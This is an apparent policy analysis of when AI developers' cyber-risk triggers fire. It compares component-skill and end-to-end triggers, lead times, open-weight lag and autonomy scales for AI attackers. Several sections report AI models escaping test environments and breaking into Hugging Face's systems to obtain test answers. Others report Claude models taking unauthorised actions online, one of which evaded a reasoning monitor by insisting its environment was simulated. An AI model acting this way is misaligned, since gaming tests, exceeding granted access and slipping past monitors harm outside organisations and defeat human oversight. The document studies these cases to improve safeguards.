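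Many defenders don't have access, because two hundred organisations is a small fraction of those that write or run important software. Some of the benefit reaches the others, because Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and OpenAI lets security companies build its models into the products they sell. Harrow would receive the resulting patches. But two of its worst problems are its saved passwords and its late updates, and scanning public code won't reveal either. To find them, Harrow would need a capable model to explore its internal network, and misuse filters are likely to block that kind of activity.

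A company may also have reasons other than cyber risk to restrict access to a model. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. Cyber risk and limited computing power could both be reasons, and outsiders could more easily distinguish between them if Anthropic had published a cyber threshold that the model had crossed.

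Defenders can do some of their work without the restricted models, which limits the harm the restrictions cause them. Anthropic's business customers patched their 2,100 flaws with a public model, and AISI got useful findings from every model it tried on its own platform. The restrictions most hinder defenders who need working exploits, such as penetration testers.

### A dangerous discovery without an intrusion

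In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies' researchers had been testing unreleased models when they independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they have always existed. The statement does not mention any intrusion.

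The companies still treated the discoveries as hazardous. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

About four months earlier, Anthropic had taken a very different approach and published similar research openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

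The December weaknesses affect cryptography that people rely on, and replacing it is slow. The US government wants organisations to move to newer standards that use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to do this and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even these two rich companies could need almost seven months from the announcement, and most organisations will probably need longer. Attackers who learned the method at the start would have all that time to use it, so discovery matters much more here than for a browser bug.

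Officials did not describe the danger consistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both notices can be right if the weaknesses are serious but hard to use. Outsiders can't check this because the methods are secret.

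There are good arguments for limiting secrecy. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Another cryptographer, Matthew Green, argued in July (quoted in Willison, 2026) that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and could still find out which ones were weak.

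Exploit development is a poor test for cases like this. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers secret keys from a weaker version of the scheme. The program that proves the flaw is already close to an exploit. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed, which is much harder to check and gives an attacker nothing to run against a real system. Under a rule that required a working exploit, research like the HAWK attack might count and research like the AES result might not, although either kind of weakness could be dangerous in widely used cryptography.

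### Is exploit development a better line?

For ordinary software, exploit writing is a better trigger than vulnerability discovery. Exploit scores separate models that look alike on discovery. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview was only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 at crashing the browser but wrote four times as many working exploits. Exploits are also easier to judge, because an exploit either gives the attacker control or doesn't, whereas someone has to check whether a reported flaw is real. A company can also restrict exploit writing without stopping most of the work that leads to patches.

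Drawing the line at exploit development has weaknesses. A group that can already write exploits might need a model only to find flaws, and a model that can't write exploits may still be able to attack a badly run network. Kimi K3 failed all 41 exploit tasks but completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, in one of ten attempts. Exploit development also gives less warning than discovery. OpenAI's models went from finding bugs in hardened software to exploiting them within one generation, which left little time to prepare safeguards.

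A company could deal with the last problem by treating discovery as a warning. When a model started finding confirmed zero-days in well-maintained software, the company would thoroughly test the model's ability to write exploits, prepare restrictions and help maintainers with the extra reports. It wouldn't limit who could use the model to look for bugs until the model could reliably exploit what it found.

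Flaws that take a long time to repair need an exception. The company could treat a discovery as hazardous by itself if the people affected couldn't realistically fix their systems within, say, six months. The December weaknesses would probably qualify, but most browser bugs would not. The company would have to restrict the model as well as keep the finding secret, because a model that has found one such weakness may be able to find another.

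## How much later do end-to-end triggers fire, and is that too late?

The main argument against waiting for a model to run a whole attack is that a company would have more time to respond if it treated the ability to find flaws as a warning. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, mostly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws. Three months later, 89 days after the model's release, AISI published the first strong evidence that Astra could take over a hardened network. A trigger that depended on that evidence would have fired too late. But the delay came mostly from building and running the test, not from the model's abilities. During 2026, several models also broke into real systems while their developers were still testing them, and no trigger tied to release could have prevented that.

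### When each unit would have fired

The table starts with some of the first flaws credited to AI systems and ends in December 2026. Component skill requires a model to find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, while end-to-end operation requires it to carry an attack across a network with nobody directing it. Most of the added-harm column is unknown because no developer has published an estimate. A question mark means the entry is open to reasonable dispute.

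| Date | Event | Component skill | End-to-end operation | Either-or | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google's Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge finalists find unknown flaws | No (discovery only) | No | No | No? |
| September 2025 | Espionage campaign using Claude Code | No? | No? (people approved the major steps) | No? | Unknown |
| November 2025 | Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro has reached its cyber alert threshold | No? | No? | No? | Alert only |
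| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as High for the first time | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, perhaps as a precaution | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finds a 27-year-old flaw and completes The Last Ones | Yes? | Yes, on a weakly defended network | Yes | Unknown |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Yes? | Unknown | Yes, as a precaution | Unknown |
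| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Yes, on hardened products | Unclear on hardened networks | Yes | Unknown |
| 1 December 2026 | AISI reports that Astra solved Zero Energy | Yes | Yes, on a hardened network | Yes | Unknown |

The February entry is uncertain because OpenAI describes that model only as the first it "treated as High", which doesn't show that the model met either clause. OpenAI's reasons for expecting the High level also went beyond exploits. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, from December 2025, OpenAI's Fouad Matin pointed to the models' ability to work for long periods. He added that a defended network would easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible. His description fits the persistent Mule better than Magpie, the exploit writer.

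Google's entry is for an alert threshold, a score or judgement meant to warn the company before a model reaches the dangerous level, which Google calls the Critical Capability Level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, but Google concluded that none of the three had reached the Critical Capability Level. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published documents, reports the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

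How much later an end-to-end trigger fires depends on how difficult a target each rule requires.

| What the two rules require | Component rule fires | End-to-end rule fires | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws; crossing a weakly defended network | August 2025 | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws; crossing a weakly defended network | April 2026 | April 2026 | None |
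| Exploiting hardened products; crossing a hardened network | 1 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 91 days |

An end-to-end rule can fire before a component rule if its target is easier. An end-to-end rule that counted success against weakly defended networks would have fired in April, almost five months before a component rule that required success against hardened products. A company that wants an early trigger could use either kind of rule and set an easier target.

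The 91-day gap is also weak evidence of when GPT-6 Astra gained each ability. Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, was one of the two models that solved Zero Energy. It succeeded in every completed run, so it could presumably have done the same in September, but there was no suitable test then. Experts took five months to build one. A good component test can be quicker to set up because it can use real browsers and operating systems that already exist, without anyone having to build a simulated company around them.

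### How much time a trigger has to leave

A trigger is useful only if there is time to act on it. Let *H* be the number of days from the trigger to the first day on which the model could contribute to serious harm, and *P* the number of days that preparation takes. The trigger comes early enough if

*H* > *P*.

For misuse by outsiders, the first dangerous day for Astra was 3 September, when OpenAI released it. Three possible triggers give very different values of *H*.

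| Trigger | Date | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | 7 August | 27 days |
| OpenAI confirms Critical, mainly on component skills | 1 September | 2 days |
| AISI publishes the Zero Energy result | 1 December | −89 days |

OpenAI used the 27 days to strengthen and test Astra's protections. It found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. We don't know how long this work had to take, since OpenAI had started some of it earlier and could have postponed the release if it had needed longer. But if the work required about 27 days, the Zero Energy result would have had to arrive 116 days sooner to be equally useful.

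Although the confirmed rating was based on component skills, it came only two days before the release. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before acting, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead without most of the new protections. The precautionary finding therefore gained 25 days, while using component skills rather than end-to-end operations as the trigger gained 91 days.

Judging an end-to-end rule only by AISI's publication date would be unfair. One reason is that AISI ran the tests before it published them, although even if it had known the answer a month earlier, Astra would already have been public for 59 days. The more important reason is that a company with an end-to-end rule would have looked for end-to-end evidence before releasing the model. Astra's system card included some, from Irregular's long attack scenarios, in which Astra succeeded more than twice as often as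 Sol. OpenAI could have treated that as enough, or it could have decided that the scenarios didn't involve hardened targets and released Astra as a High model while it waited for a better test. An ambiguous result like this is most dangerous under a rule that requires proof, because the model stays unrestricted while people argue.

Organisations need to prepare too, not only developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. Harrow Freight takes 60 days to install an update. If it had begun work on the day of the announcement, it would have finished on 30 January 2027, nearly five months after Astra's release. Even starting on 7 August would have been too late. No trigger so far has given companies like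 Harrow enough time by itself, so they depend on developers to increase *H* by restricting the model.

*H* could be much longer than this, because criminals need time to adopt a new model and most attacks fall far short of severe harm. Anthropic's review of misuse up to August 2026 provides some evidence for this, since it saw no malicious hacking with its Mythos-class models. But Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so the absence of misuse may show that the restrictions worked, not that they could have been imposed later.

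### Models that broke into real systems during tests

A model can do harm before release, without a malicious user, as soon as its developer gives it tools and a task, as happened in 2026. The analysis above leaves out this kind of harm because it is based on the assumption that harm starts with release.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. The models were taking a test of exploit writing, with their safeguards reduced, and broke in to get the answers. No person had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Astra did not.

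Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them a real connection. In a separate incident, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

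Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins by their own models during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

The next table lists the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the ratings they had, and their results on The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended range.

| Model | Incident | Developer's cyber rating | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | July 2026 | None published | None published |
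| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | Completed 7 of 10 runs |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic has no cyber threshold | Finished version completed 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic has no cyber threshold | Not among the first two models to complete it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic has no cyber threshold | Earlier Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 |
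| Anthropic's internal research model | Disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic has no cyber threshold | None published, but roughly as capable as Mythos 5 |

A trigger based on end-to-end attacks against weakly defended networks would have covered Sol and probably Mythos 5, but not Opus 4.6. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real organisations in January, three months before any model completed the range, and the finished version failed all ten of its attempts to complete it. A trigger based on attacks against hardened networks would not have covered any of these models at the time.

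Sol helped attack what OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls "hardened production environments", but it failed every run of Zero Energy when AISI tested it later. The most likely explanation is that the internal research model did the hardest parts and Sol's agents followed methods that model had already worked out. The agents in the incident also shared what they learned across many separate test runs, so together they had far more computing power than one agent on a cyber range. An end-to-end test of a single model can therefore miss what a group of models will do together.

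The Hugging Face case reverses the usual order, because the end-to-end evidence came first. The agents went from a goal to stolen data with nobody choosing their next step, which looks a lot like what OpenAI's novel-strategies clause describes. That was in mid-July, seven weeks before OpenAI applied the Critical level to Astra because of its component skills. Fortune (2026) asked whether the models in the incident had met the Critical threshold. One expert thought that on "a plain reading" they had, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days. Fortune also noted that the wording leaves room for dispute, partly because of the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer directly. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which means it had not given the internal research model that rating.

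An end-to-end trigger that fires because a model has attacked a real company is late by definition. But OpenAI's framework already had both kinds of trigger, and the component trigger didn't fire either. The wording of the threshold made little difference if OpenAI ran the model with reduced safeguards before deciding whether it met the threshold.

OpenAI had other warnings. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent's activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July. So *H* was between two and six weeks, which was more than enough time to stop a test, but nothing required anyone to do so.

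Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. Its first search, which covered about 141,000 test transcripts, missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A rule that relies on real incidents to reveal a model's abilities could therefore be seven months late even when the developer holds all the evidence.

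### Open-weight models limit how long safeguards matter

A developer's safeguards protect the public only until someone can get the same ability elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI points out that the developer of such a model can't monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking.

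If the same lag of four to seven months applies to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between early January and early April 2027. Safeguards in place at release would protect people for that whole time, but safeguards introduced on 1 December, after the Zero Energy result, would protect them for only about one to four months. Waiting for that result would leave people unprotected for 42% of a seven-month lag, or 73% of a four-month one.

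The two ends of AISI's range come from different kinds of test. On separate hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. This suggests component skills spread faster than the ability to run a whole attack. If so, a component trigger fires earlier, but the safeguards it triggers also lose their value sooner.

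However, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, less than four months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so, but it failed every ExploitBench task. In this case, the ability to cross a weakly defended network had spread quickly, while exploit writing was still confined to restricted models. AISI considers its comparison on ranges weaker evidence than its comparison on separate tasks, because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also warns that its figures don't show whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in April.

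The lag matters more because attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Once an ability reaches open-weight models, an attacker who fails can often afford to try another target.

### What early triggers cost

The argument for waiting is that early triggers will often be wrong. For example, Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the dangerous level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but after more analysis Google DeepMind concluded that it had not. By then Google had also redefined the level in terms of real-world harm, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't even reach the alert threshold.

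False alarms are acceptable if the potential harm is bad enough. Suppose that 10 of the next 100 models will be dangerous, and that an early trigger catches all 10 but also flags 40% of the 90 harmless ones. Of its 46 alarms, 36 will be false. Acting on all of them makes sense only if catching one dangerous model in time does more good than acting on 3.6 false alarms does harm. That is clearly true for a model that could shut down a power grid, but it may not be for one that would lead to a few more break-ins at companies like Harrow.

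Restricting a model also hurts defenders, who lose help finding and fixing flaws. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they choose safeguards. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend". A short lag before open-weight models catch up also limits this loss, since defenders who can't use the restricted model can download a similar one a few months later. But they lose the head start over attackers that was supposed to justify the restriction.

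An early trigger can also become uninformative. OpenAI first rated a model High in February 2026. The rating later covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which could already find serious zero-days, and by September it also covered the small GPT-6 Luna. If nearly every new model is rated High, customers and regulators learn very little from the rating. Staff inside the company may also come to treat it as routine.

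Google's alert threshold has a similar problem. At least four Google models have reached it without reaching the level it is supposed to warn about. An alert should come early, and Google deployed protections in response, but an alert that is always on can't show whether the latest model is closer to the danger than the one before. The tests behind the alert didn't help much with this in November 2025, because the older version of Google's skills test was nearly too easy to be informative and the newer version was still too hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older version and none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish.

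An end-to-end trigger has fewer of these problems. If a model has taken over a hardened network by itself, nobody needs to argue about whether its skills would matter in practice, and defenders are more likely to accept the restrictions. But this certainty came 89 days after Astra's release.

### Ways to gain time

**Alert thresholds** set below the danger threshold work only if models improve gradually enough for one to land between the two. Suppose a company considered a model dangerous when it succeeded in 50% of Irregular's long scenarios, and set its alert at 40%. Sol, at 27%, would not have set off the alert, and Astra, at 59%, would have passed both levels at once. Zero Energy would have worked even less well for setting an alert, because OpenAI's models went from never solving it to always solving it.

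Component skills make better alerts. When Sol found promising bugs in hardened software, a company could have taken them as a warning that the next model might be able to attack whole networks, and started building a suitable range to test it. This would also have dealt with the testing delay, which accounted for most of the 91 days.

Google's framework lets the company test more often or adjust the alert if models are improving too quickly. Google can also move the alert if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is sensible when the alert was set too low, but outsiders need to know when it happens because they can't otherwise distinguish raising an alert from ignoring one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, praises Google's new Tracked Capability Levels, but these leave out hacking, where they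 would probably have been most useful in 2026.

**A "cannot rule out" standard** requires a company to act while it is still uncertain. Google has adopted one for all its critical levels, so if it can't rule out that a model has reached a level, it labels the model accordingly and applies protections. OpenAI did much the same for biology in June 2025 and for Astra in August 2026. This gained 25 days with Astra, at the risk of false alarms like Google's. The standard depends on how thoroughly a company has tested the model. A company can't rule out much about any new model after one day of testing, but it may feel able to rule out too much after a month of easy tests. The standard works best if the company says beforehand which results would let it rule out a level.

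An **either-or rule** can't fire later than a rule based on only one of its clauses. With Astra, it meant acting before the release instead of waiting for a range that didn't yet exist. With a model like Mule, the end-to-end clause would fire first. The drawback is more false alarms. If each clause wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and the errors are independent, the combined rule wrongly flags 19% (1 − 0.9²). That is a fairly small drawback for a rule that covers two very different kinds of dangerous model, especially if the first response to an alarm is more testing rather than a ban.

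None of these three would have prevented the Hugging Face incident unless OpenAI had applied it to a model it never planned to release. **Triggers on internal use** would cover such models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards throughout development only for models rated Critical. Its requirements didn't cover the internal research model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it, only a few employees used it, and it had no Critical rating. Google's framework has a similar gap. Google assesses a model's critical abilities before its first external release, and it requires protections against cyber misuse only for external use. A separate tier for models that might undermine human control does cover risky internal uses, but it is based on a model's stealth and awareness of being tested, not its hacking skill.

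OpenAI has since introduced a trigger that avoids most disputes about definitions, such as whether a target was hardened or a strategy novel. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all internal use with tools.

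This kind of trigger leaves much less time to respond than a capability rating does, but the response also takes much less time. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, *H* would have been more than 24 hours and *P* about half an hour. These figures assume that someone is willing to stop the test, which didn't happen on 27 June.

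Monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on its own incidents, they missed the most worrying one, involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Other systems that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch the behaviour. In a simulated version of the same exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

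Testing therefore creates a timing problem for any capability trigger, because a developer needs protections for testing in place before it knows whether the model is dangerous. To find out what a model can do, the developer switches off its safeguards and tells it to attack something. These incidents occurred during such tests. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet set conditions before they run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards.

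## Can a graded scale of autonomy replace a yes-or-no trigger?

The triggers discussed so far are all yes-or-no, so they depend heavily on words such as "hardened" and "many". A graded scale would measure how much of an attack a model can run by itself. A company could then add safeguards as its models moved up the scale, instead of taking on every duty at once. But a scale can't replace triggers completely, because each duty still has to start at some point on the scale, and because a model can be dangerous without much autonomy.

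### Four things that vary separately

A grade for an AI attacker could measure at least four things. Autonomy is how rarely a person has to make a decision. Coverage is how many phases of an attack the model handles. Difficulty is how well defended the target is, and reliability is how often the attack works.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A model that checked Harrow Freight's servers for outdated software every night, with nobody watching, would be very autonomous but cover only reconnaissance. A model that could run the whole attack but asked permission before every command would have full coverage and almost no autonomy. GPT-5.6 Sol was fully autonomous on AISI's Zero Energy range, where it had no human help, but it failed every time.

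Even autonomy by itself may be too much for one number. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of AI systems, divides it into five dimensions: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority it has, and whether it can create sub-agents. The paper argues that risk comes from combinations of these, so it avoids a single autonomy level. It does label the agents in its scenarios, from A0 to A4:

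- A0 agents only give advice.
- A1 agents carry out pre-approved transactions within narrow limits.
- A2 agents do multi-step tasks with periodic human checkpoints.
- A3 agents change live systems and delegate work under standing authority.
- A4 agents can change workflows, create lasting services, negotiate for resources or alter how other agents get their authority.

Averaging two scores can hide which skill makes a model dangerous. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, gives each model one score for finding vulnerabilities and another for how far it gets through a seven-stage attack on a live network, then averages them into a Cyber Weapon Index. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, which gives it an index of 80. Suppose Magpie, the exploit writer, scored 90 and 20, and the persistent Mule scored 20 and 90. Both would have an index of 55, although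 they are dangerous for opposite reasons and need different safeguards. Booz Allen publishes both scores, so its readers can see the difference, but a rule based on the index alone would treat the two models the same.

### Grading by the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and several newer scales are based on the levels of driving automation set by SAE, the standards body for vehicle engineers. Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington give the clearest scale for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define each level by what is left for the user to do.

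| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Makes the plans and decisions, and calls on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for an important action |
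| L5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

ARC, a method for companies to rate the risks of AI agents they build for their own use, adopts these levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. The cyber definitions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't use these levels or any of the other scales described here.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its abilities. A highly capable agent that has to consult its user before every action is at a low level, and a weak one that works alone on simple jobs can be at a high level. This separation helps product designers but is a problem for a safety framework, because an attacker can redesign the product. If a company released a hacking agent at L4, a criminal with some programming skill might be able to remove the approval steps.

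People applying a safety framework therefore need to know the highest level of autonomy at which a model would still succeed. Feng and colleagues propose a test that comes close to measuring this, called an assisted evaluation. The evaluator chooses a success rate and first runs the agent with no help. If the agent reaches that rate, it is at L5. If it doesn't, a person starts giving approvals, then feedback, then hands-on help, until it does. The least help the agent needs determines its level. Most current tests can't identify this level because they measure autonomy through capability scores, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes in its review of definitions and benchmarks.

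### Scales for hacking

Two other scales deal with hacking specifically, but their numbers don't correspond. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) grades security tools in *Cybersecurity AI*, including one developed by his employer, Alias Robotics. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* grades attackers' use of AI. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, designed its scale to help defenders tell serious threats from marketing.

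| Level | Mayoral-Vilches | Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person works with no tools at all | No such level |
| 1 | Ordinary tools carry out commands, and a person makes every decision | Experimenting: people build prototypes and demonstrations |
| 2 | AI suggests a plan, and a person carries it out | Adopting: attackers use AI for phishing emails, research and code |
| 3 | AI completes attack sequences in well-defined situations, and people handle the unexpected | Optimizing: AI writes commands or adapts code during an attack |
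| 4 | AI handles the whole security assessment with minimal human help | Transforming: AI agents plan and use tools over many steps, with a person involved |
| 5 | AI does everything, in all conditions, with no human involvement | Scaling: AI runs whole campaigns with no human oversight |

Mayoral-Vilches also lists four abilities: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating. A system needs the first three for Level 3 and all four for Level 4, so his levels measure the range of a system's abilities as well as its autonomy. Mitigating means fixing the vulnerabilities the system found, which an attacker has no reason to do. On a strict reading, a model that broke into companies without human help but never suggested a fix would stay at Level 3.

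Two raters could also both assign Level 1 and mean different things, because papers define the levels differently. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses the same 0-to-5 scale but describes Level 1 as AI that filters alerts or recognises simple patterns. In Mayoral-Vilches' version, Level 1 covers ordinary tools that never suggest what to do next.

Recorded Future's levels combine how sophisticated an attack is with how seriously anyone is using it. It puts PROMPTFLUX, a program that used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code, at Level 1 because the program was experimental. It found no confirmed case at Level 5. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) supports the view that most AI malware is still experimental. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 405 samples, and only 12 of them had turned up on its customers' protected machines. But both studies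 mainly cover malicious software, and an attacker who has a coding agent run ordinary tools may leave no unusual software to collect.

RAND grades attackers by their resources instead. Its lowest class is one amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and the second is one professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third is a criminal syndicate that can put ten people and $1 million into an operation. The fourth is an ordinary state operation with 100 people and $10 million, and the fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with 1,000 people and $1 billion. These classes would help describe how much an AI model adds, but they don't measure how often a person has to step in.

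### Three cases on one scale

Feng and colleagues' scale is the best of these for comparing attacks, because it measures only one thing and an evaluator can check most of it against a record of what people did. The table applies the scale to three cases and lists the other three qualities separately.

| Case | Autonomy | Coverage | Target | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | L4, or perhaps L3 | Reconnaissance to theft | About 30 real organisations | "A handful" |
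| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | L5, or lower if 3 in 10 is too few | Everything after the initial break-in | Weakly defended simulated network | 3 of 10 runs, later 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | L5, or perhaps L4 | Everything after an accidental foothold | Hardened simulated network with no security team | 12 of 12 runs |

The operators of the espionage campaign approved the major steps, which fits L4. But they also gave general direction during reconnaissance and reviewed findings that were sometimes false. A rater who counted this as feedback would choose L3. L4 seems to fit better, because most of the operators' decisions were brief approvals. Under either rating, we can't tell whether Claude would have succeeded at L5, because nobody ran the campaign without the approvals.

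Mythos Preview worked alone, so a rater who looked only at the set-up would choose L5. In an assisted evaluation, the level would depend on the required success rate. If the evaluator required 50%, the version AISI tested in April would miss L5 with 3 successes in 10, and the later version would reach it with 6 in 10. To find the April version's level, someone would have to run it again with a person giving approvals.

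Astra succeeded every time, so it meets the required success rate. Any dispute about its level would be over the foothold inside the network that AISI gave it by mistake. Feng and colleagues count supplying a password as the kind of help a user gives at L4, and a foothold serves much the same purpose. But nobody helped Astra after the attack started, so L5 is the more natural reading.

The two laboratory tests are therefore at the same level, although one network was weakly defended and the other was hardened. The campaign is at a lower level, but it was the only case that harmed anyone. A company that set its safeguards by autonomy alone would have wrongly treated the two tests as equal and the campaign as less serious than both.

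Raters would disagree even more if they used different scales, which could put the same espionage campaign at Level 2, 3 or 4. Recorded Future rated it Level 4 of 5 and noted that human decisions kept it out of Level 5. Mayoral-Vilches argues that any required human click limits a system to Level 3. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) grades AI agents with access to email and a command line on a third scale, where a Level 3 agent must recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. Claude reported obtaining credentials that turned out not to work, so a rater might put it at Level 2 on that scale.

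### Measuring the length of the task

Continuous measures avoid some of these arguments because nobody has to choose a level. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) includes a scale from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on which Level 2 means tasks that take several minutes and Level 4 tasks that take a day. METR later turned the same idea into a continuous measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would need.

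AISI calculates a time horizon for hacking from its separate tasks, usually at 80% reliability. It estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

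The measure combines difficulty with reliability and keeps autonomy fixed, since the model never gets help. It doesn't measure coverage. An eight-hour reverse-engineering task still tests a single component skill, so a long horizon is only indirect evidence that a model could attack a company.

The horizon's main advantage is that evaluators can follow it over time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If the doubling time is *D* months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

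2^(12/*D*).

Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months more than doubled the expected yearly growth factor, from about 2.8 to 5.9.

Other estimates are close to the faster one. AISI's figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, found by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested its tasks with ten security professionals. Lyptus put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours at 50% reliability, which isn't comparable with AISI's horizons at 80% reliability.

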